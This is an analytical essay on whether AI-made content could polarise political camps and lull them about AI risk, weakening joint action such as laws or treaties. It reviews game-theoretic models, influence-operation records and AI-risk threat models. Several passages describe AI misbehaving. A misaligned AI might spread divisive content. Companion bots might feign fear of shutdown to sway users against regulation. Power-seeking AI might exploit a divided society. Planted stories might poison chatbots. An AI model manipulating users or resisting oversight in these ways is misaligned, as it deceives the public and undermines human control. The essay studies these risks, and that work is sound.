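# AI-Driven Political Polarisation and the Weakening of Joint Responses to AI Risk

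## The claim, and the terms it needs

Political polarisation is the splitting of a society into opposed camps. Political scientists first studied it as disagreement over policy, and *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field then widened to include the distrust and contempt that supporters of one party feel for supporters of another. AI matters here because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent political text at almost no cost and can tailor it to each reader. Some people who study the risks of AI worry that this will damage society's ability to deal with AI itself. If advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, several of the remedies will need support from people who vote for different parties or live in rival countries, and people who despise each other and are not worried about AI may not give it.

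The claim has four links. AI-generated content reaches people in opposing political camps. The content makes each camp think worse of the other, and it makes both camps think AI is harmless. Then, when AI requires a joint response, the response fails. "Joint response" here means action on AI risk that works only if several camps, parties or countries support it, such as a law, a treaty or a pause in development. No single study has tested the whole sequence. Researchers have measured some parts of it, inferred others from work on different subjects, and only proposed a few.

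Suppose the US Congress is debating a bipartisan bill that would require companies to test powerful AI systems for safety before releasing them. Someone who wants to defeat the bill has a language model write to two voters. Carol, a Republican in Ohio, reads that the bill was written by coastal liberals who look down on towns like hers and want bureaucrats to decide what her computer may tell her. Dana, a Democrat in Oregon, reads that right-wing billionaires wrote it to crush smaller competitors and that Republican voters will cheer them on. Both messages add that "dangerous AI" is a scare story about a glorified autocomplete. The sender succeeds if both women shrug when the bill comes up and each would be embarrassed to find herself on the other's side, even if neither becomes an activist.

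Carol and Dana now agree about AI, which is an odd feature of the claim. A pollster who asked them about the bill would find no disagreement.

### A campaign or a side effect

In the strong version of the claim, somebody deliberately sends both messages. The sender could be a government, a company, a political faction or, more speculatively, a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This version needs a motive, and *Polarization by Design* (2025) offers one for political elites, using a mathematical model in which leaders pay to shift public opinion. A leader without rivals does best by pulling society towards an even split, because a divided public is cheap to swing either way later. Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. A leader who expects to lose power to a rival has to be more careful, since the rival can swing the same divided public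 back. However, the model concerns policy preferences and leaves out the harm that matters most here, a reduced capacity to solve problems together.

The weak version of the claim is that AI deepens political division as an unintended side effect, and that attention to AI risk suffers. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes one such mechanism, in which feed algorithms show people posts that lean systematically towards hostility between groups, and polarisation emerges from people's interaction with the algorithms without anybody planning it.

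Attention could matter even if nobody changes their mind. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) finds that when voters hold similar views on one issue and widely different views on another, making the divisive issue more prominent increases both polarisation and animosity. If voters mostly agree on AI safety but not on immigration, a feed that fills up with immigration would both raise hostility and draw attention away from AI. This application to AI is an inference. Inattention is also not quite the same as thinking AI harmless, since someone may believe AI is dangerous but never come to care about the issue, though the effect on a bill could be much the same.

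### Dislike and disagreement

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the opposing political camp. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a person feels towards a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. If Dana gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 30, the gap between her ratings is 45. The standard score is the average gap across a sample.

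*The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people rated the other party more coldly. The gap fell between 2012 and 2016 because people had cooled towards their own party. It can therefore shrink without hostility falling, so anyone who wants to know whether AI makes camps hate each other should look at the rating of the other side as well as the gap.

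An essay from the Hoover Institution mocks the darker readings of thermometer scores, remarking sarcastically that with so much hatred about, it is surprising that voters dare to leave home on Election Day. The scores also depend on whom people are asked to rate. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* uses ratings of six named politicians, three from each party. Erdogan and colleagues note that people often dislike the other side's leaders more than its voters, so Carol may loathe a Democratic senator but get on well with Dana.

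Behavioural experiments give some independent support. Iyengar and colleagues review experiments in which people divided money with strangers and gave less to supporters of the other party. In another experiment, participants chose between two school pupils for a scholarship, and about four in five partisans picked the pupil who shared their party. Even when the pupil from the other party had clearly better grades, the probability of choosing that pupil never exceeded 30%.

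Trends in affective polarisation vary across countries, which matters for anything like a treaty. *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* finds an upward trend in eleven countries and a downward one in six. Only seven of those trends are statistically significant. Six of the seven are upward, including those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and the other, in Australia, is downward.

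Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy questions. Iyengar and colleagues take no side in a long dispute over whether ordinary Americans have moved apart in this sense. The dispute is hard to settle partly because of party sorting, in which opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership. Suppose 50 of 100 voters support a policy and 50 oppose it, with each party split evenly. If people then switch parties until all the supporters are in one and all the opponents are in the other, the parties will be completely divided on the policy even though no one has changed their mind about it.

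Disagreement and dislike are only loosely connected. In the model from *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization*, animosity always rises when positions become more polarised around the boundary between two parties, but it can also rise in other ways. Iyengar and colleagues point to settings where dislike grew while disagreement shrank. In the experiment behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), conversations with an AI that broke partisan stereotypes reduced hostility without changing people's opinions on the issues.

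The distinction matters because people who disagree can still cooperate, and often do. A legislator who worries about jobs and one who worries about biological weapons can vote for the same testing law for different reasons. Each needs to believe that the other will keep the bargain and that their own side won't see it as a betrayal. Dislike weakens both beliefs. So if AI only pushed Carol and Dana further apart on taxes, it might do little damage to a joint response on AI, but it could do a lot of harm by making each more convinced that the other is wicked, even if their views on taxes stayed the same.

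*Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) cites evidence that dislike between political camps can be as strong in multi-party systems as in the United States, and that it is particularly high in Sweden. The paper also considers the idea that coalition politics should discourage open hostility because parties have to work together. Swedish parties still form governments with one another's support, which suggests that hostility makes joint action harder but doesn't prevent it.

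Complacency about AI risk is harder to measure than either kind of polarisation. It means believing the danger from AI to be smaller than the evidence warrants, and so seeing no need to act. Surveys can record only how worried people are, and experts disagree widely about how worried they ought to be. A message that calms somebody whose fears were exaggerated has not made them complacent. A fall in concern after exposure to AI content is therefore evidence of complacency only when combined with a judgement about how large the danger is.

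### Where the idea comes from

By 2020, when GPT-3 was new, people working on AI safety were already discussing "persuasion tools": software that tests and targets propaganda, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and coaching programs that tell a human persuader what to say next. They argued that such tools might improve faster than the defences against them, and that ideological groups would use them on their own members, to keep them loyal, as well as on outsiders. The forecast was fairly modest, a gradual decline in how well society reasons together. But a society that gets worse at noticing and solving problems in general will also get worse at noticing and solving AI problems, and this would happen just when it most needed to solve them. The argument runs from the spread of content, through strife between ideologies, to the failed response, and it doesn't involve messages that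 AI is harmless.

Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws on evidence up to September 2021, describes the intermediate steps in more detail. On Barnes's reading of the evidence, short messages from strangers barely persuade people, whereas friends and partners probably influence them a good deal. The supply of human time has always limited that sort of influence, and an AI companion or assistant removes the limit. People who fear manipulation by somebody else's AI would then restrict themselves and their children to sources that match their ideology. In the extreme case, this leaves isolated ideological groups with little ability to cooperate.

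The essay also comes close to the complacency link. In its pessimistic scenario, companies facing regulation use their companion bots to turn the public against it. The bots arouse sympathy by presenting themselves as afraid of being modified or shut down, so users would oppose regulation without concluding that AI is safe. Barnes is openly unsure about much of this, puts the threat at perhaps a tenth the size of the standard scenarios in which AI systems themselves seek power, and doubts that social media has increased polarisation at all.

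More recent work has moved the argument from individual minds to institutions. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from separate harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. Each might be manageable alone, but some of them weaken society's capacity to respond to the others. Inequality causes unrest, emergencies take up governments' time, and rich people insulate themselves and lose interest. Disinformation leaves people with false beliefs, distrust of good sources and different pictures of the world, so they struggle to agree on the problems AI raises. Bales then argues that AI systems trying to seize power would be more likely to succeed in such a society, because people would be slower to see the danger and to agree on what to do.

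Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. Bales sets aside the ways AI might help, such as by detecting disinformation, and concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. A blog post, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion and uses the term "hot mess" for a bad outcome with many causes at once, none of them decisive.

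Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, write of "sociopolitical risks", by which they mean threats to a society's ability to work out what it wants and to get it through institutions that answer to the public. Their argument is the weak version in nearly pure form, because they assume that every AI system does what its operators intend. Two of their mechanisms bear directly on the chain:

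- Chatbots that learn to please will tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users and flattering the views they already hold. Beliefs harden in millions of private conversations that no opponent ever gets to answer.
- Producing plausible political content becomes cheap while checking it stays slow. Even when the truth is recoverable, it may not become common knowledge in time for people to act on it.

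They conclude that if AI wears down public consensus and the enforcement of rules, society loses the means to coordinate against more advanced risks from AI. They also address the objection that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet and will adapt again. They reply that AI leaves years to adjust, where earlier technologies left decades. They may well be right, but they assert this difference in pace without measuring it.

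Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe a mechanism with the opposite effect. If journalists, politicians and voters all consult a few similar models, opinion may converge on the models' default answers. The researchers admit that they can't predict whether convergence or hardening will prevail. Convergence would hinder anyone trying to divide the camps, but it wouldn't prevent complacency, since people can converge on the view that AI is harmless as easily as on any other.

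The general worry is now common in surveys of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that persuasive AI could erode people's ability to cooperate and to address collective action problems, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes "loss of consensus reality" in one of its named risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a useful standard of proof, which is to assess the effect on coordination and response rather than the quantity of synthetic content. These works mostly lack the specific pairing in the letters to Carol and Dana, hostility towards each other and calm about AI. Park and Tegmark's game-theoretic model of why people under a common threat fail to unite comes closer.

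### Links that hold or fail separately

Each link needs its own evidence. AI content might reach everyone but change very few minds. It might make the camps more hostile to each other and also more afraid of AI, if each began to fear what the other would do with it. That fear could help a law to pass. Reassurance about AI might also work on people who are not hostile to their opponents.

Hostility may also not affect how people act. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes in the American public, compares people with low, medium and high affective polarisation. The most polarised were the most willing to support partisan censorship, while the least polarised were the most willing to support closing polling stations in the other party's areas and showed the most support for political violence. All the differences were small. Breaking democratic norms differs from refusing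 to cooperate on AI, so the study does not settle the last link, but it gives reason not to assume that dislike changes how people act.

A joint response can also fail without hostility or complacency. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how a flood of AI-written comments on a proposed regulation could overwhelm the agency that has to read them. This could happen to an agency trying to regulate AI even if the public were united and very worried about AI.

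"Chain" is a slightly misleading word, because neither hostility nor complacency has to cause the other. The chance that a joint response fails depends heavily on whether failure requires both or only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the messages are certain to arrive, and that hostility and complacency each have an independent one-in-two chance of taking hold. The response then fails one time in four if failure requires both, and three times in four if either is enough.

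## Why division and complacency can defeat a joint response: the formal models

The formal models that bear on this claim address other problems. One is about rulers who rob their subjects, another is about workers whom AI may replace, and a third is about political leaders who need majorities. None includes two hostile parties that have to pass an AI law together. The models are still useful because building one requires specifying exactly when people who share a threat will act together, and these conditions are narrower than sayings about unity suggest.

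### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asks why officials ever respect citizens' rights. He answers that they do so when it is in their own interest, which depends on whether citizens will react together to a violation. He therefore treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem, in which each citizen's best action depends on what the others will do.

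The simplest case has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler may take wealth from both groups, and each group then resists or gives in. Resistance has a cost and works only if both groups take part. In a version used in laboratory experiments, each group loses 6 units when a raid on both succeeds, but the ruler gains only 6 in total because the raid destroys half of what the groups lose. The remaining values are illustrative. Each group starts with 8 units, and resistance costs 1.

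| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 1, B has 2 |
| A gives in | A has 2, B has 1 | A has 2, B has 2 |

A does better to resist if it expects B to resist (7 rather than 2), and to give in if it expects B to give in (2 rather than 1). Both "everyone resists" and "everyone gives in" are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither group can do better by changing its own choice alone. So two groups with identical interests, who both know that the ruler is robbing them, may submit because neither expects the other to resist, even if they don't dislike each other or underestimate the ruler.

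The ruler can do better by robbing only A and giving B a share as a bribe. Suppose this reduces A's payoff to 2 and raises B's to 9. If B joins A in resisting, B gives up the bribe, loses another 1 by resisting, and ends with 7. B therefore prefers to stay out whatever A does, and A cannot win alone. Weingast argues that citizens find such asymmetries hard to resolve without some central direction.

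B still has a reason to help A if the ruler may turn on B later. Helping today lowers B's payoff by 2 units, from 9 to 7. If the ruler later robs B, A's help would raise B's payoff by 5 units, from 2 to 7. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, B should help today if there is more than a 40% chance that the ruler will turn on B and that A will then return the favour. This calculation is rough, but it includes both complacency and division, the two halves of the claim about AI. B will put the chance near zero if B thinks either that the ruler will never turn on B or that A would never keep its word.

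Communication appears to make joint resistance much more likely. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, ran a laboratory game in which a leader could take from a victim and share the proceeds with a beneficiary. Joint resistance succeeded 15% of the time when players' communication was restricted and 58% when they could write freely. In a separate experiment, they had groups instead of individuals make each decision in a repeated game. Groups resisted as often as individuals did, and communication could again help to deter the leader.

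If that carries over to politics, content that stops Carol and Dana from listening to each other could do damage even if it didn't change their opinions. This is an inference, because the participants were playing assigned roles for money and the experiments did not vary how much they disliked each other.

A catastrophe caused by AI would probably hurt both women, so on that risk their position looks more like the case in the table than the case with the bribe. But the benefits of AI can be uneven. A region that gains data centres and tax revenue while another loses jobs is in something like B's position, and an opponent of regulation wouldn't need clever messages to keep the first region out of a coalition.

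### A conflict fought in battles

Park and Tegmark (2023) apply this sort of reasoning to AI in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They imagine a "pro-human movement", which wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers instead of replacing them, and an "AI replacement movement", which wants no such restrictions. They examine the division between people whose livelihoods AI is already taking, such as illustrators and writers, and people who may lose theirs later.

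The pro-human movement has *m* parts, and its opponent has *n* parts. A side with one part is completely united. The two sides fight one battle at a time. The movement wins the conflict once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and loses once it has lost *m* more than it has won. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet repeatedly until one has no money left, with each part of a side corresponding to one of a player's coins.

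The chance of winning a battle depends on how strong the parts are. The movement has a total strength *F*, which covers people, money, public support and morale, and the opponent has a total strength *sF*. The number *s* is therefore the opponent's relative strength, so that *s* = 2 means an opponent twice as strong. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. A battle pits a part of strength *F/m* against a part of strength *sF/n*, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The movement wins a given battle with probability

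$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + sm/n}$

and it wins the whole conflict with probability

$q = \dfrac{1-(sm/n)^m}{1-(sm/n)^{m+n}}$

When *sm* equals *n*, each side has an even chance of winning each battle. The second formula can't be used in this case because it divides zero by zero. Instead, *q* equals *m*/(*m*+*n*).

Suppose the opponent is twice as strong and has two parts, so *s* = 2 and *n* = 2. A united movement then has an even chance in each battle, but it loses the conflict if it loses the first. If it wins the first, a second win gives it victory, while a loss puts it back where it started. Its overall chance of winning is one in three, or 0.33. If the movement splits into two parts, its chance in each battle drops to one in three and its overall chance to 0.20. If it splits into four, the figures are one in five and 0.06.

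In this model, division weakens a movement in each battle but also lets it absorb more defeats, and the second effect matters more if the opponent is weak enough. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best when *s* is sufficiently large, and that the movement's chance of winning then falls towards zero as it splits into more and more parts. Their proof doesn't cover weak opponents, for whom the result is false. Against an opponent in two parts, a united movement does better than one in two parts only if the opponent has more than two-thirds of the movement's strength. Against an equally strong opponent in ten parts, the movement does best in four parts, with a 97% chance of winning, compared with 90% if it unites.

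The result also depends on how far strength decides battles. Park and Tegmark add a "randomness parameter", *R*, which replaces *sm/n* in the formulas with (*sm/n*)^(1/*R*). The calculations above use *R* = 1. If *R* is close to zero, the stronger side nearly always wins a battle, and if it is very large, every battle is close to a coin toss. With *R* = 2 and the rest of the example unchanged, a united movement and a movement in two parts both have exactly one chance in three of winning, so uniting achieves nothing. Unity is still the best choice against a strong enough opponent, whatever the value of *R*. This also holds if each side fights better on its own ground. But the opponent may need to be much more than twice as strong. Park and Tegmark assume that AI's backers are already that strong, citing the money available to them and the steady improvement of the technology. That may be right,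 but nobody has measured it.

### Why a member stays out

Even when unity would help everyone, somebody has to pay for it. Suppose the movement has *m*₀ parts and could merge into a smaller number, *m*₁. Merging costs each member *c*, once and immediately. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit *b* in every later period. Members care less about benefits that come later, at a rate *r*, and adding up all the future benefits gives a present value of *b*/(*e*^*r* − 1), where *e* is the constant 2.718. A member refuses to unite if

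$\dfrac{1}{e^r-1}\cdot\dfrac{b}{c}\cdot\bigl(q(m_1)-q(m_0)\bigr) < 1$

A member refuses if the cost exceeds the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning.

Suppose a member's yearly gain after a victory would equal her one-time cost of joining now, and she discounts the future by about 10% a year. Then *b*/(*c*(*e*^*r* − 1)) is 10. In the example above, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.33. Ten times the difference is 1.33, which is above 1, so she joins. If she believes the benefit is only half as large, the figure falls to 0.67 and she waits. If the benefit is unchanged but the cost rises by half, the figure is 0.89 and she also waits.

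Park and Tegmark derive five weaknesses from this rule. The last column of the table gives a figure for the same member under each weakness, and she refuses whenever that figure is below 1.

| Weakness | What it means | Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Caring little about the future (high *r*) | Discounts by 20% a year instead of 10% | 0.67 |
| Naivety | Underestimating the harm from the opponent's victory, compared with the cost of preventing it (low perceived *b/c*) | *b* seems half as large | 0.67 |
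| Collaborationism | Expecting to gain from the opponent's victory (negative *b*) | *b* is the same size but negative | −1.33 |
| Defeatism | Thinking the opponent unbeatable (very high perceived *s*) | *s* seems to be 20 instead of 2 | 0.07 |
| Complacency | Thinking the opponent feeble (very low perceived *s*) | *s* seems to be 0.2 instead of 2 | −0.61 |

The paper argues that a complacent member expects to win with or without unity and so sees no point in making sacrifices for it. In the worked figure, however, a member who believes that *s* is 0.2 calculates that a united movement has a 90% chance of winning and a movement split in two has a 96% chance. She therefore thinks unity would do harm and would refuse it even if it required no sacrifice. She applies the model correctly but starts from a false belief about the opponent.

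In ordinary usage, complacency about AI risk covers both what the table calls naivety and what it calls complacency, but a message would have to change different beliefs to produce each. When Dana reads that "dangerous AI" is a scare story about a glorified autocomplete, the message changes *b*, because she concludes that there is little harm to prevent. A message that the courts and existing regulators could easily stop any reckless company would change *s*. She could accept that AI might be terrible and still see no need to do anything.

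Fear can discourage people from acting together if it makes them defeatist. A member who thinks the opponent is twenty times as strong puts the chance of victory below 1% whether or not the group unites, so she doesn't take part. Telling people that nothing can stop AI might therefore protect an AI company from regulation about as well as telling them that AI is safe. This means a rise in public alarm doesn't by itself show that a joint response has become more likely.

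### From workers to parties

Park and Tegmark model current and future victims of automation, not political parties, and none of their variables represents hostility. The natural way to apply the model to Carol and Dana is to treat hostility as a higher *c*, though the paper doesn't make this interpretation. Dana might face embarrassment or arguments with friends for supporting the bill, and a politician who cooperates with the other party might face a primary challenge.

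Dana may instead suspect that Republicans would take the credit for the law or use it against people like her, in which case hostility lowers *b*. Or she may think that Republicans would abandon the bill halfway through. The rule can't represent that suspicion, because it assumes that members who agree to unite do so. Weingast's model fits it better, because each group has to guess what the other will do.

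If this interpretation is roughly right, the model helps show whether a joint response fails only when hostility and complacency are both present, or whether either is enough. The member in the example starts at 1.33. If hostility raises her cost by a fifth, the figure falls to 1.11, and if complacency lowers the benefit she perceives by a fifth, it falls to 1.07. She still joins in either case. Together they bring it down to 0.89, and she refuses. Weak messages of the two kinds might therefore fail separately but succeed in combination, while a strong message of either kind could be enough on its own. Someone who starts at 5 would join despite both weak messages. A campaign's effect depends heavily on how many people are already close to the threshold, which cannot be learned from the model.

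Park and Tegmark's rule for forming a coalition lets any member veto a merger, which exaggerates how easily unity breaks down, at least for domestic laws. If ten members each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten agree only about 35% of the time. A treaty that every major country has to sign works somewhat like this, but a bill in Congress can pass without unanimous support.

However, the paper examines only whether unity would hold once everyone had agreed to it. When any member can veto, mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because one member who changes her mind achieves nothing if another still objects. A movement could satisfy the rule for every member and still fail to unite, like the two groups that submit to the ruler because neither expects the other to resist.

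The model also takes people's beliefs as given. It describes what happens if Dana comes to think that *b* is half as large, but not how hard it would be to make her think so.

### The historical cases

Park and Tegmark cite wars and corporate public relations as evidence. In Italy in 1796 and 1797, Napoleon had 38,000 troops against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. He separated the two armies, forced the Piedmontese to surrender, and then beat the Austrians. In the First Balkan War of 1912 and 1913, the Ottoman Empire split its field armies into groups, which the Balkan states defeated one after another. In North Africa during the Second World War, an Italian force of 150,000 held defensive positions too far apart to support each other. A British-led force of 36,000 routed it and took 130,000 prisoners.

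The corporate cases are closer to AI. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created the anti-litter charity Keep America Beautiful. Its advertisements told individuals that they caused pollution and could stop it, which moved attention away from the companies that made the packaging. According to Park and Tegmark, this split environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter immediately from those who thought litter was a distraction from the packaging itself. They give a similar account of the Council for Solid Waste Solutions, a plastics-industry group that promoted recycling even though scientists had warned plastics executives as early as 1973 that sorting plastic was "infeasible".

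These cases give the model only modest support, and the paper claims no more than preliminary corroboration. Division worked in all of them, so estimating how often the tactic succeeds would also require counting the campaigns that tried to divide an opponent and failed, and the divided movements that won anyway. The military examples also provide little evidence about hostility, since the Italian positions in North Africa fell because of the distance between them. The environmentalists disagreed about priorities and may have come to dislike each other, but the companies seem to have benefited mainly because much of the movement's energy went into a less threatening cause. That is closer to the weak version of the claim about AI, in which attention drifts away from the danger, than to a plot to make two camps hate each other.

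Park and Tegmark's main example from AI is about complacency. In 2022 some illustrators wanted to fight image generators immediately, while others had heard that the technology was overhyped and decided to wait. A year later the images were much better, and some of those who had waited were losing work. Park and Tegmark suggest that they missed their best opportunity to act. That may be true, but the paper doesn't show that earlier or more united opposition would have changed the outcome. The screenwriters' case is more encouraging. They went on strike while they still had leverage and won protections against AI after 146 days. Park and Tegmark also collect remarks by AI-industry leaders that could encourage each of the five weaknesses, but note that the remarks do not prove an intention to divide anyone.

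### A leader who wants an even split

In the battle model, the opponent benefits from a divided movement but does nothing to divide it. *Polarization by Design* focuses on the decision to divide. In each period, a leader wants either policy 1 or policy 0, depending on circumstances. Circumstances favour policy 1 with a fixed probability, so the leader's preferred policy can change from one period to the next. The leader needs majority support to enact a policy, but can choose either one if opinion is split exactly in half. Enacting the preferred policy is worth *H* to the leader. The leader can also pay to shift public opinion, and each extra point costs more than the last.

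Suppose that shifting a share *x* of the public costs *kx*², where *k* measures how costly persuasion is, and that *H* is 1. In a single period the leader will never spend more than 1 to gain 1, so the largest worthwhile shift is 1/√*k*. That is 10 percentage points when *k* is 100 and 20 points when *k* is 25. A leader whose policy has 35% support needs another 15 points. That shift costs 0.56 when *k* is 25, so the leader makes it, but 2.25 when *k* is 100, so the leader leaves opinion alone.

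The leader gains an incentive to divide the public when planning ahead. Suppose the leader wants policy 1 this year and 56% of the public already supports it, so no persuasion is needed. But there is an even chance that next year the leader will want policy 0 and will have to shift 6% of the public to get it. At *k* = 100 that shift would cost 0.36, so the expected cost is 0.18. If the leader instead spends 0.04 this year to reduce support to 54%, next year's expected cost falls to 0.08, for a total of 0.12. Ignoring discounting, this is the cheapest plan available. The leader therefore spends resources to weaken support for a policy they currently favour, because they may want the opposite policy next year.

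The paper proves that a leader without rivals never moves opinion away from an even split, whatever the starting point, and that cheaper persuasion makes the leader's next step at least as large. The second proof holds the value of later periods fixed as the cost of persuasion changes, although that value should also depend on the cost. The paper's simulations account for this and give similar results. When persuasion is expensive, the leader leaves opinion unchanged from most starting points, but as it gets cheaper, the leader intervenes from a much wider range of them and moves opinion faster. Better forecasting, which AI might also provide, has a less consistent effect, because a leader who is confident of wanting the same policy next year has less need to insure against wanting a different one.

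The calculation changes in the version with two leaders, A and B, who take turns in power and always want opposite policies. Suppose A is in power, 55% of the public supports the policy that A wants, and *k* is 100. If A does nothing, B will take power next year, easily able to win a majority for either policy, and will do the opposite of whatever A wants by then. But if A spends 0.25 to raise support to 60%, B would have to spend 1 to gain 1, and in the model B doesn't do so. The current policy survives, and there is an even chance that A still wants it. That chance is worth 0.5 to A, which justifies spending 0.25. The paper calls such a position a "semi-lock". Here A has made the public less divided to stop B from changing the policy.

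If AI lowers the cost of persuasion enough, political competition may stop being much of a safeguard against manufactured division. When *k* falls to 25, the cost is low enough for B to shift opinion by 20 points, so A would have to raise support to 70% to be safe. That would cost 0.56, more than the 0.5 it would bring, so A gives up on the lock. If *k* falls below 4, B could turn even a unanimous public, and no lock is possible. The paper's simulations of a long contest show a similar pattern. High costs can leave society in a stable state of broad agreement, but when costs are low, opinion converges on an even split because neither leader can keep the other out and both want a public they can move quickly.

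The link to the claim about AI risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the model, polarisation means an even split on one policy question, whether or not the two sides dislike each other. A public that split 50–50 but got on well would count as maximally polarised, while Carol and Dana would not count as polarised at all on AI. The model also assumes that the cost of moving opinion depends only on how many people must move. Supporters who hate the other side may be much harder to shift, which would give a leader who valued flexibility good reason not to make them hostile.

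The leader in the model also wants to be able to act. If that leader decided after an accident that AI needed strict regulation, an even split would make the law easier to pass. The claim about AI requires someone who wants a public that cannot be brought to act at all. The semi-lock is the part of the model more relevant to that claim, but it works by making the public agree. If a faction persuaded 70% of voters that AI needed no regulation while persuasion was still fairly expensive, a later government could be unable to afford to change their minds.

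## Who could run such a campaign, and how it would reach both sides

In the last of those models, a politician pays to move opinion and knows exactly what the effect will be. Real senders have less clear-cut motives, and software that nobody designed to move opinion might affect Carol and Dana in much the same way as a deliberate campaign.

### States, parties and companies

The strong version of the claim requires a sender who wants both camps to be hostile to each other and calm about AI. Ordinary political motives usually explain only half of this. A party gains when its own voters despise the other party, but it has little reason to write to the other party's voters, and even less to reassure them about AI. A company facing a testing law would like everybody to think its products are safe, and WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that groups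 tied to the AI industry spent heavily on the American races. But such a company benefits from hostility only if voters would otherwise unite behind the law. A rival state may be glad to see Americans quarrel about anything, but if it is behind in AI, it might prefer them to be frightened of the technology, because their fear could slow American companies down.

These are inferences about motive, and a sender could have both aims. If a bill's main strength is that senators from both parties support it, a company that wanted to defeat it might attack the alliance instead of the bill.

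States have the clearest record of writing to both sides. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts, posed as Americans of opposite politics. It ran one Facebook page as a group of Texan conservatives and another as a group of American Muslims. That May it used the pages to call rival demonstrations outside the same Islamic centre in Houston on the same day, and real people turned up on each side. Apart from its subject, this campaign closely resembles the letters to Carol and Dana.

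*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content there, with no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. Such uneven exposure limits what a campaign can do. Suppose a platform's million users see the agency's posts a million times in total. With the same split, ten thousand of them would see an average of 70 posts each, and the rest about a third of a post.

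*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017* (Bail et al., 2020) studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats over a month. It found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts substantially changed any of six measures of attitudes and behaviour. The people who did interact tended to follow politics closely and to have online circles that already agreed with them, so the accounts may have had little left to change.

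Neither result proves the operation was useless. Both concern Twitter, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. They see the operation's real limits as practical, because people had to write the posts. This cost money, limited how fast the agency could post and made it slow to replace messages that weren't working. Language models loosen all of these limits.

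By 2025 AI companies were catching such operations among their own customers. Anthropic reported in April that a commercial operation with several clients had used its Claude model to run more than a hundred accounts with invented political identities. The operation used Claude to write posts and to choose when each account should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though nothing they posted went viral. In June OpenAI described an operation of Chinese origin that had used ChatGPT to write posts for both sides of divisive arguments in American politics and to make profile pictures for the accounts. Companies can describe only the operations they catch, so these reports don't show how common such operations are or how many succeed unnoticed.

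A sender can also skip social media and write for chatbots. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. The copying is well documented, and Schroeder and colleagues infer from how the sites look that their main audience is the software that gathers training text for language models. If a planted story gets into a model, the sender no longer needs to find Carol and Dana or know how they vote, because both may ask the model about it. The paper does not measure how far such stories have changed what chatbots tell people.

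All these operations were about ordinary politics. They are evidence that people will pay for the method and that some senders write to both sides, but they don't show anyone using the method to spread calm about AI.

### When nobody is behind it

Suppose a news site in Ohio has a language model write ten headlines for every story and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. Nobody at the site wants its readers to hate Democrats. But if headlines about Democrats sneering at people like them win slightly more often, and the site gives the model past winners as examples, then within a year its headlines may resemble what a hostile campaign would have sent those readers. Feeds that rank posts by engagement select messages in a similar way.

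*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) places this kind of process within a much larger argument that the economy, culture and the state have served people tolerably well partly because all three need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to carry them. AI could take over each of these roles. People would still vote and shop, but their choices would matter less and less, and they could gradually lose control of society without any AI system trying to seize it.

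The part about culture bears most directly on hostility. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as variants that compete to spread. An ideology may spread because it helps the people who hold it or because it exploits their weaknesses, but there has always been a limit to the damage. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed in competition with others. AI could weaken this limit in two ways:

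- Models can produce and test variants far faster than people can. They might find more polarising political narratives and more compelling conspiracy theories before anybody has had time to learn to resist them.
- AI systems could carry ideas to one another. An ideology that no longer depended on human followers could flourish while harming nearly everyone who lived under it.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that other institutions would fix this. A government could regulate AI-made culture, but that would give it considerable control over what its citizens hear. They expect many remedies to shift the danger elsewhere in this way. They also expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over what people believe and do, which might make it harder for people to coordinate against these dangers.

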